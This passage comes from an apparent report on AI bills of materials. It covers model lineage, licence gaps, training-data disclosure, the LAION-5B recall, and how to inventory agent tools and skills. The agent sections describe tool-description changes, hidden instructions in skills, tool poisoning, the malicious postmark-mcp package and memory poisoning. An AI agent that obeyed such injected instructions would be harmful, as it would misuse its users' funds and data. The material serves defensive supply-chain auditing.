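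Leaving out one parent of a merge is particularly misleading because the record still looks complete. Suppose the retailer's base model was a merge of a general model and a medical model whose licence forbids commercial use. If the developer named only the general model, the retailer's lawyers could trace the recorded lineage to its start without seeing the restriction. Friedman and Leiserson accept that merging and extensive retraining can make lineage hard to document precisely.

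### How much lineage do publishers declare?

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the declared family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Publishers on the site can name a model's parent and tag the new model as a fine-tune, quantised copy, adapter or merge. A tool that copied only the parent's name into a CycloneDX list of ancestors would lose the information about how the new model was derived.

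One family in the study begins with a Granite 3.1 model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantised copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children. Across the site, the researchers counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. The longer chains contain the shorter ones, so the three figures overlap. Some models were nearly 40 generations from the start of their family, counting only the first parent listed for each merge.

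*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, or 29.6%, had a tag naming a base model. The study could include only the relationships that publishers had declared. The share may have changed since then, as the site had 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely models are related.

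The other 70% may include models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. An original model and a fine-tune with an undeclared parent can look the same, because both lack the tag. An inventory's author can avoid this ambiguity by writing "trained from scratch" where that is true and marking an undocumented parent as a known unknown.

Sometimes the information appears outside the tag, in the text of the model card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that picks out model names from this text. It found the right base model for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models, nearly all of them fine-tunes, whose base models the researchers already knew. A scanner that reads the whole card could therefore fill some, but not all, of the gaps.

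Even a declared parent may be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that Hugging Face doesn't verify the tag that names it. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), people who release models and people who reuse them both named undocumented base models as a main obstacle to tracing lineage. The other was that records are scattered across different sites.

Publishers often don't say what they did to a parent model, such as whether they fine-tuned or quantised it. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict this missing information from configuration files and tags, using data on 317,133 language models. With the predictions added, the number of chains in which they could follow each step rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned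 out to be steps in longer chains.

These results suggest that existing records don't show most of the structure. But the new labels are predictions, and a wrong one in an inventory could mislead an investigator. The researchers suggest that a website could offer such predictions to publishers when they upload a model, which seems better than putting unchecked predictions in an inventory.

### Licences and documentation along the chain

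Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different licences in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links. Some licences let people release modified versions under other terms, so a change isn't necessarily a breach. But the changes tended to be from more restrictive licences to looser ones. When the parent had Google's Gemma licence and the child had a different one, for example, the child's was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are permissive licences without Gemma's restrictions on use. The Gemma licence also requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement.

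Ajibode and colleagues looked for conflicts in the sequence of licences along each chain. They classed 34.8% of the licence patterns as incompatible using the existing records, and 36.8% after adding their predictions. In the most common conflict, a model had a non-commercial licence but its descendant's licence allowed commercial use. The retailer's lawyers could spot such a conflict from the inventory only if the inventory links the quantised copy to the base model.

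A model may also have a licence label but lack the documents that go with it. Permissive licences generally allow reuse if people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. When a model included both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. An inventory with "MIT" in the licence field could therefore record the label accurately and still leave the retailer without the text it needs to comply.

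Derived models also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". To learn the base model's limits, the retailer will often have to go back to the original card, and it may need the cards in between to learn about later changes.

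### Hosted models

The retailer can't inspect any files for its hosted fallback model. Its gateway sends requests to an endpoint under a model name, and the AI company decides which weights to run. If the name is an alias that the company can point to a newer model, the fallback could change while the inventory stayed the same.

If the company offers a name for a fixed version, the retailer should use and record that name. The retailer would still be relying on the company's promise, because it can't compute a hash to confirm that the weights are unchanged. The company could, for example, replace them with a quantised copy to save money. A contract could require notice before any such change. The inventory could then include the date of the latest notice and list the missing hash as a known unknown.

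It is just as hard for customers to see which models a model was made from. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 coding model on 19 March 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026), a developer then found evidence that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

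Moonshot responded the next day with a public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation" for Composer 2. It said Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". By Moonshot's account, then, Cursor had permission to use the model, so the issue was disclosure to customers.

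Cursor confirmed the connection too. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. This gives some idea of how much Cursor changed the model, but an inventory still needs a lineage link. Cursor's training started from Kimi's weights, so a serious flaw in Kimi would be a reason to test Composer 2 as well.

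Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now documents that Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the more successful attempts. Rush's summary on Cursor's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 has the same base.

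A customer who wrote an inventory on launch day might have listed Cursor as the maker of Composer 2 and left the parent model blank. If the customer's rules required a special review for models derived from Moonshot's, nobody would have known that Composer 2 needed one. The customer can now fill in the parent model, but anyone who uses Composer 2 only as a hosted service still has no weights to compare with those of Moonshot's Kimi.

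## What can be recorded about training data?

A company can run a model without having the data used to train it. It can hash the model files, but the weights don't come with a list of the training texts. The company can record the exact version of any data it holds itself, but for the rest it depends on what the developers kept and chose to share.

### Four kinds of dataset

Friedman and Leiserson want an AIBOM to cover data for training, fine-tuning, evaluation and retrieval, among other uses. The support assistant depends on all four.

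| Kind of data | In the support assistant | Who knows what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, from which a model first learns | The text behind the base model and the hosted fallback | The developer of each model |
| Fine-tuning data, which adapts a trained model | The old support tickets, and whatever the developers used to refine their own models | The retailer for the tickets, the developers for the rest |
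| Evaluation data, which tests a model | The developers' tests and the retailer's own trial questions | Whoever ran each test |
| Retrieval data, which the system looks up as it answers | The manuals and return policies in the document store | The retailer |

Retrieval data is the easiest to correct. If the retailer's staff delete an outdated return policy from the document store, the assistant can no longer look it up. But deleting an old support ticket has no effect on an adapter already trained on it. The inventory therefore needs to describe the tickets as they were on the day of training, even if the retailer later deletes some of them.

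A buyer needs to know about evaluation data to interpret a test score, even though this data doesn't change the model's weights. If the test questions were also in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 AI companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training and test data overlapped.

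### Fixing a version

Even a dataset's name can be unreliable. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from the records of models on Hugging Face and could match only 10,193 to a dataset there. Many of the names lacked the owner's account name.

Datasets also change more than model files do. The retailer adds tickets every day, so "support tickets" refers to different data each week. A pretraining dataset may combine web pages, books and code from many collections, each with its own versions and licences. Some datasets link to images instead of containing them. LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators, is a list of more than 5.8 billion image links with captions. Two people who download the images a year apart will get different sets, because some links will have stopped working and some pages will have changed.

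A manifest, which is a list of files and their hashes, can fix a version. Suppose the retailer exported its tickets to three files before training the adapter. With made-up, shortened hashes, the manifest would be:

```text
refund-cases.csv    c9e4...
tickets-2024.csv    a31c...
tickets-2025.csv    5f08...
```

The retailer then computes a hash of the manifest, say 7b20, and puts it in the inventory. If someone later changes one ticket from 2024, the second line of the manifest changes, and so does the manifest's hash. Comparing the old and new manifests would show which file changed. For a list of links like LAION-5B, the manifest would need a hash of each image as well as its address, because the image can change while the address stays the same.

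Friedman and Leiserson warn that hashing can be difficult for very large datasets or for documents in a shared folder. For data that changes often, they accept a dated release in place of a version number. The retailer could save a dated copy of its document store every night and hash that copy.

The manifest's hash doesn't show a buyer whether the tickets contain card numbers, whether the customers agreed to this use, or where the text came from. It also doesn't show that the retailer trained the adapter on these files, which would take a separate kind of proof. A full manifest can also leak information if the files are small and predictable. Someone who guessed the exact text of a one-line ticket could hash the guess and look for a match.

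### Describing the contents

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that the creators of a dataset write down why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what uses they intend for it, and how they will distribute and maintain it. A datasheet helps people choose a dataset, but software can't easily search it because it is written in prose.

Documenting a large collection is also a lot of work. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, reported that datasheets were becoming less common. They attributed this to the effort of crediting so many sources and to growing scrutiny over copyright. They added that even if every source had a good datasheet, it would be hard to combine hundreds of them into something a person could use. They built a tool that generates a summary of the sources, languages, tasks and licences in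 a collection.

Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, is designed for software to read. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, can include their hashes, and describes how to turn the files into records that a training program can read. An inventory could refer to the Croissant file instead of repeating its contents.

The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its data provenance standards for businesses that exchange data. The 2024 version groups its fields under source, provenance and use. Some fields record where to find consent documents and in which countries a company may process the data. These would help the retailer's lawyers more than a hash would. In 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop a formal standard from this work.

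Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list has fields for a dataset's name, version, location, hash, sensitivity, licence, supplier and creator, and for supporting documents such as a datasheet. They leave original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history for later because these are harder to describe consistently. That seems realistic, but these fields would matter most if someone discovered a problem in an old source.

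### Missing and wrong licences

A field is useful only if people fill it in accurately, and researchers have checked licences more thoroughly than any other field. Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, they searched the paper, the code repository and the hosting page for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code.

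More than 70% of the datasets had no specified licence on popular hosting sites. A search for licences reduced that share to 30%, so most of the missing licences did exist. When Hugging Face listed a licence, it belonged to a different category of permitted use from the creator's own in 66% of the cases analysed, and it was often more permissive. A scanner that copied these labels into an inventory would have copied the errors. Even the corrected licences were the creators' own claims, and some creators may not have owned the material they collected.

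Later audits suggest that the problem has persisted. In their earlier study, Jewitt and colleagues checked datasets labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that only 2.3% included both the full licence text and a copyright notice.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to applications that use those models. In 62.3% of 232,270 such chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive Apache 2.0 label and appears in 1,656 applications. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence, and three have share-alike terms, which require anything derived from the data to keep the same terms.

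Across all the chains in which every licence was declared, share-alike terms lasted from the dataset to the application only 4.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. Developers who dropped share-alike terms did not necessarily break the licence. They often argue that the US doctrine of fair use allows them to train on copyrighted material, and courts decide that case by case. But if an inventory gives only the model's licence, the retailer's lawyers can't tell from it whether a dataset had share-alike terms that might apply.

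The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on unlicensed data. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled pictures, was used to train 243 of the models in the study. Clear licence records for a few dozen old datasets could therefore improve thousands of inventories.

All these figures describe the more open part of the field. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare any training datasets, and the study covers popular models in that group. The figures for the other 92.9% might be better or worse.

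### What the largest developers disclose

Commercial developers often disclose less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public information. Two people independently scored every answer, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

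Twelve of the questions were about how a company acquired its data, including several on the five largest sources of a particular type, such as licensed or synthetic data. The average score on these twelve was 31%. Another five questions covered the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether outsiders could access it, and whether they could recreate it. The average on these five was 15%, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero.

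IBM got full marks on both sets of questions. Without IBM, the averages would have been 25% and about 8%. OpenAI scored 8% and zero, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on both.

Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little about its training data. Anyone can download the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta models that the researchers scored, but each company met only one of the five criteria on data properties, the one for data size. If the retailer's base model came from a developer like these, it could hash every weight file and still know little more about the pretraining data than how much there was.

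Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

### The recall of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a widely used dataset, included links to images of child sexual abuse. Its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly compared image fingerprints with databases of known abuse material and didn't look at the images themselves. They found 1,008 working links. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and urged everyone who had a copy to delete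 it or remove the suspected links.

LAION (2024) describes how it cleaned the dataset for the reissue. In early 2023 it had computed hashes of the original images to stop anyone from substituting false images by changing what a link led to. These hashes later let it check the dataset against lists of hashes from child-protection organisations and remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. Many of the links were probably dead by then. The method would have missed abuse images that weren't on the organisations' lists.

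LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. People with an old copy could compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one lacked. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison wouldn't reveal which ones led to abuse images. A record of hashes made the recall of the dataset itself work well, at least for people who knew they had a copy.

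Finding the models trained on LAION's data was harder because no complete list of them existed, so LAION could publish a warning but couldn't identify everyone who needed it. Outsiders knew about Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, because its developers had disclosed the source of their data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google's first Imagen model was trained on an older LAION dataset, and Google said that later versions hadn't used LAION's data, which outsiders couldn't verify.

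To trace its model to LAION-5B, a company using a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion would have needed two links in its inventory, one from the fine-tune to Stable Diffusion and one from Stable Diffusion to LAION-5B. With those links, the company would have known to investigate, but not whether the model had learned from the abuse images, because developers often train on a filtered part of a dataset. To find that out, it would have needed the developer's manifest of the images used in training.

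The Canadian Centre for Child Protection faced a similar problem after it found abuse images in NudeNet, a smaller dataset. It found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used an image classifier trained on it. A citation doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on the data, so a list like this is only a starting point.

Cleaning the dataset did nothing to the models that had already learned from it. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples:

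$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta g$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ is the direction of change computed from the batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a batch containing a harmful image moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.48. The developer can't undo this later by adding 0.02, because every following step started from weights that the image had already affected. The sure way to remove the image's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of the influence.

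David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the cleaned dataset but also called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had singled out stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION's announcement, more than eight months after the report. Runway, which removed it, called this a planned retirement of old research models. The removal didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

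### The case for keeping data private

Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose their training data. Choosing and cleaning data takes money and skill, and a detailed list would help competitors copy the result. It could also help people sue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, after a court ruled that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. The risk of being sued explains the secrecy, but it is a poor argument for secrecy from a buyer's point of view, because buyers want to know about such legal problems.

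The privacy argument for withholding details is stronger. The retailer shouldn't send its tickets to anyone who asks for an inventory, because they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Even a list of links can expose people. While LAION was cleaning its dataset, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. Publishing those links would have made the harm worse. Detailed source lists could also show an attacker where to plant bad data.

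Most of these concerns are about publishing the data or an itemised list of it, but an inventory can be useful without either. The retailer could describe the tickets as a private dataset containing personal information, give the dates they cover and the hash of the manifest, and keep the manifest private. It could list the hosted fallback's pretraining data as a known unknown and give the date the AI company declined to name it.

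IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose much more than most do. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the others, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand this information. But Wan and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy to choice, because they found such wide differences between companies.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The requirement also covers open-weight models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources in more general terms. For content collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount collected,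 with a lower requirement for small companies.

The retailer could link to these summaries from its entries for the base model and the hosted fallback. A summary has no hashes and doesn't show whether a particular page or image was in the data. But if another dataset as large as LAION-5B has to be withdrawn, the summaries should at least show which general-purpose models on the EU market were trained on it.

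## How are tools, agents and outside services listed?

Current formats can record which outside services a system calls, who runs them and what kinds of data they exchange. The formats have few fields for the text those services send to the model, or for what the model may do without human approval. A list made when a company builds its system can also go out of date quickly, because outside parties control some of the components.

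### What an agent depends on

An agent is an AI system in which a model decides what to do and uses tools to do it. The retailer's support assistant is an agent because it can look up orders and issue refunds.

When the assistant connects to a tool server, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a set of inputs. The assistant's software adds this list to the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, so they work much like instructions. If the payments firm changed "use for refunds under $50" to "use for any refund", the model might start issuing $500 refunds. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore argues that reviewers need to see what authority a tool server presents to an agent, as well as which package a company has installed.

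Some agents also use skills, which are folders containing instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), the agent loads the instructions into its context and may run the scripts with its own privileges. An attacker can hide harmful commands in either, so a scanner that checks only the scripts could miss an attack written in ordinary English.

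| Part | How it can change the assistant's behaviour | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote tool server | New tools, descriptions or results | The payments firm |
| Skill | New instructions or scripts | Its publisher, if the retailer installs the update |
| System prompt | New standing instructions | The retailer |
| Permissions | More actions allowed without approval | The retailer |
| Document store | New text for the model to read | Anyone who can edit the documents |
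| Another company's agent | Different answers or requests | That company |

All of these can alter the assistant's behaviour without any change to its own code. The retailer can log changes to its prompt and permissions because its own staff make them, but it has less control over the refund server. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), connecting to a remote server requires only its web address, and the software fetches the latest tool names and descriptions when it reconnects.

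### What the formats and the G7 list cover

CycloneDX lists a remote tool server as a service. Ecma International describes fields for the service's address, whether it requires authentication, what data it exchanges and whether a call crosses a trust boundary, such as the one between the retailer's network and the payments firm's. An entry for the refund server might be:

```json
{
  "services": [
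    {
      "bom-ref": "refund-server",
      "provider": { "name": "Payments firm" },
      "name": "Refund tool server",
      "endpoints": ["payments.example/refunds"],
      "authenticated": true,
      "x-trust-boundary": true,
      "data": [
        { "flow": "inbound", "classification": "Order and card details" },
        { "flow": "outbound", "classification": "Refund status" }
      ]
    }
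  ]
}
```

A privacy reviewer could see from this entry that card details leave the retailer's network. But the entry doesn't list the server's tools or the largest refund the assistant may issue. The retailer could add these as name-and-value pairs, though another company's software might not be able to interpret them.

The Services profile in the test version of SPDX 3.1 is designed to record more about suppliers, including where a service stores data, how reliable it should be, and which other providers it depends on. If the payments firm rented its servers from a cloud company, the retailer could list that company too. The profile can also cover weaknesses that don't come from software, such as a badly configured server. Its published use cases don't mention tool descriptions or prompts. The new Operations profile appears to cover mainly business context, such as export classifications.

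The "system data flow" element in the G7 guidance covers external APIs, the protocols that agents use to communicate, and data exchanged with the web. "Tools used by the AI system" appears only as an example under infrastructure software, in the same list as firmware and package managers. Prompts, tool descriptions and an agent's permissions have no elements of their own, although a company could describe some permissions under security controls.

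The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how much it can decide by itself. The group agreed that this could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, but left it out because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. That is a reasonable diplomatic explanation, but without the element, an inventory may not show an important difference in risk. An assistant that drafts refunds for staff to approve could have the same models and tool servers as one that pays them automatically, yet a compromised refund server would be much more dangerous with the second assistant.

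### When a tool server changes overnight

Suppose the retailer builds its assistant on Monday and saves the refund server's tool list in the inventory. That night, the payments firm adds a tool for changing the account that receives a refund, and rewrites the description of an existing tool. The assistant reconnects on Tuesday morning. With made-up hashes, the two records would be:

| What the retailer records | Monday's build | Tuesday's operation |
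|---|---|---|
| Server address | payments.example/refunds | payments.example/refunds |
| Tools offered | `check_refund`, `issue_refund` | `check_refund`, `issue_refund`, `change_account` |
| Hash of the `issue_refund` description | 61ab… | e0d7… |
| Tools called | None yet | `check_refund`, `issue_refund` |
| Hash of the server's code | Unknown | Unknown |

Monday's inventory was accurate when the retailer made it, but by Tuesday it is missing a tool that can redirect money. A list of only the tools the assistant called on Tuesday would also omit it, because the assistant hasn't used it yet. The retailer therefore needs to record both the tools the server offers and the ones the assistant calls. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a similar record for skills, which would separate those available during a run from those the agent selected, activated or excluded.

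Neither record would show a change in the server's code if the tool list stayed the same. For example, the payments firm could start keeping card details for longer, and the retailer would still see the same tools and kinds of answers.

The retailer might not notice the new tool either. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that the software connecting to these servers doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Under the G7 guidance, the inventory should include the date of the latest update to any part of the system, but the retailer can't fill that in correctly without knowing about the update.

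### How often public tool servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had a change in their description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Most of these servers had new descriptions, which could be harmless.

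The silent changes also include moves by 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the connecting software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the study couldn't measure changes like the one to the refund server.

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. They also tested a separate group of remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

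Even honest updates to tools can make an AI system perform worse. When Liu and colleagues used a language model to imitate typical updates, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 13.7% and 14.4% worse on tasks that used the updated tools. Adding or modifying tools hurt performance, while removing unnecessary ones made little difference. Newer models may handle such updates better, but the retailer would still want to retest its assistant after each one.

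Many public servers are also poorly maintained. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned, and found that many relied on the same few software packages. A flaw in one of those packages could affect many servers. A company can list the dependencies of a server it runs itself, but for a remote server it has to ask the operator.

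Kraishan's security scan found mostly ordinary weaknesses. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that 7.6% of the 14,353 servers with available code had a serious weakness, usually because they accepted connections without proper checks. The scan found no obvious tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, but it could have missed disguised cases. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests this is because careless developers produce both.

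### The postmark-mcp update

The npm package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. The security company Koi reports that 15 versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark says it had not published its own MCP server on npm and that the package impersonated it.

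ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version of postmark-mcp to 17 September 2025. The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations used the package and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week. But ThaiCERT reports only just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Neither download figure measures how many people were running the malicious version.

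A company that had pinned an earlier version, which prevents automatic updates, would have kept the clean code until someone chose to upgrade. If its inventory listed version 1.0.16, the company could have matched it to OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages. OSV published the entry on 26 September, nine days after the release, and until then the company could not have told from the version number that the package was malicious.

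A hash would have shown that the code had changed, but every legitimate release also changed the hash. Someone would still have had to read the new code, or run it and check the emails it sent. Comparing the code with the previous version would have made the extra line fairly easy to find.

A list of permissions would have shown that the package could send email, but so could the clean versions. A rule that blocked copies to unapproved addresses could have stopped the theft, but only if the company's mail system enforced it. Recording such a rule in an inventory does not enforce it.

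If the supplier field had named the independent developer, a reviewer could have asked, before anyone installed the package, why Postmark wasn't the publisher. But if someone had filled in "Postmark" because of the package's name, the inventory would have listed the impersonated company as the supplier.

A run-time list of the assistant's tool calls would probably also have missed the theft, because the package added the hidden recipient after the assistant asked it to email the right person. Email logs would have shown the extra address, and both Koi and Postmark told users to check those logs. Deleting the package from npm didn't remove installed copies, so users also needed to know which of their machines had it.

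### Malicious skills in public registries

Estimates of how many public skills are malicious vary widely. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed by manual review that 400 (about 0.3%) were malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already claimed to check for security problems.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports a higher rate for ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. It confirmed that 627 of the 66,157 skills available on 20 April 2026, or about 0.9%, were malicious. A few publishers were responsible for most of them. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the platform's own signals labelled more than 30% of ClawHub skills suspicious or malicious. These labels include unconfirmed suspicions, so the two figures measure different things.

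One campaign can also distort the measured share of malicious skills. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which 341 of 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious. The ClawHavoc campaign accounted for 335 of them. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a later Cisco estimate that the campaign had planted more than 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub at the time. A company that picked skills from an established publisher would have faced a different risk from one that picked them at random.

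One scanner's result is a weak basis for an inventory entry. *After the Party* (2026) found that three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three covered. If the retailer recorded only "scan passed", a reader wouldn't know whether another scanner had flagged the same skill. The entry should name the scanner and give the date of the scan.

The retailer should also keep a copy of each skill it installs. Of the 627 malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits*, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry on 15 July, less than three months later. Removing the others protected new users, but a company that had recorded only a skill's name might have been unable to check what it had installed.

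### Proposals for agent inventories

Researchers have proposed several inventories for agents, some of which are only designs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches a list that includes system prompts, the contents of an agent's memory at startup, and tool servers, but offers no working tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a CycloneDX-compatible file that lists each skill's hash, declared permissions and dependencies. The file would fit easily into existing software, but a skill's declared permissions may not match what it does.

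*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) presents a format that records what an agent may do. Its fields include the agent's level of autonomy, the actions that need human approval, what its passwords and keys give access to, and whether it keeps logs. The format can also store a hash of the system prompt, so a buyer could tell that the prompt had changed without reading it. A company can mark any field as unknown.

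They described 13 open-source agents in this format, then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their program identified every change. This is a modest result, because the program compared two structured records and all the changes were in fields it checks. If the retailer let its assistant issue larger refunds but forgot to update the record, the program would not detect the change.

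Dutta and Moharir also report that their format covers 14 of 16 capabilities, while ordinary SBOMs and earlier AI inventories cover two at most. They chose the 16 capabilities themselves and designed the format to include most of them. Their scores for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident involving the agents are more informative. The coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and the agents built to search documents averaged 21.0.

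*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines an inventory with a record of what the agent does. An ordinary log might show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether a user requested the deletion or a malicious document tricked the agent into it. The system links each action to the goals, documents, memories and tools that led to it. An investigator can start with a suspicious item and trace where it came from and what it affected.

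Li and colleagues built this as a plugin for OpenClaw and used it to reconstruct four attack scenarios, including one in which false information stayed in an agent's memory between sessions. This shows the method can work, but four chosen cases aren't enough to estimate how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm in everyday use.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) has a similar title but a different purpose, which is to keep an inventory current using software agents. One agent records the starting environment, another watches for code that the system loads while running, and a third applies the company's rules on which vulnerabilities matter. This method could catch a library that a build-time list missed, but it wouldn't by itself show why an assistant issued a refund.

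### Should an inventory follow the system as it runs?

Some agents exist only for a single task and may use tools and authority that nobody listed in advance. Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AIBOM can't fully capture such a system. They support work on monitoring it as it runs, but consider the methods too immature to require of everyone.

By contrast, *Inspect with AgBOM*, part of OWASP's Agent Observability Standard, describes an inventory that updates whenever an agent, tool server, tool, model, memory or knowledge source is added or removed, or its capabilities change. In the retailer's case, the new refund tool would trigger an update on Tuesday morning. The CycloneDX version is still a working draft, and OWASP is looking for help with versions for SPDX and SWID, another inventory format.

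Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping the declared list and comparing it with what the system does. CycloneDX 2.0 is due to cover both the list and the behaviour. OWASP expects that an agent could record its own behaviour, and that a test suite or outside assessor could then check the record. The check would matter because a compromised agent might leave out the actions an investigator needed to see.

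The disagreement is partly about what counts as an inventory. A list of the tools available at a given time is still an inventory, even if software updates it every hour. A full record of the assistant's conversations and decisions is closer to a log. It would contain customers' private information and cost more to collect and store.

Friedman and Leiserson are right that regulators shouldn't yet require full run-time records, given how little testing the prototypes have had. But the measurements of tool servers are strong evidence that the retailer should update its list of tools more often than it releases new software. Kraishan recommends that the connecting software store each server's address and the hashes of installed packages, then alert the user if either changes. This is a simple precaution that needs no new standard. The retailer could do the same with tool descriptions and hold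 back any new tool until someone has reviewed it.

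## How complete are the inventories produced today?

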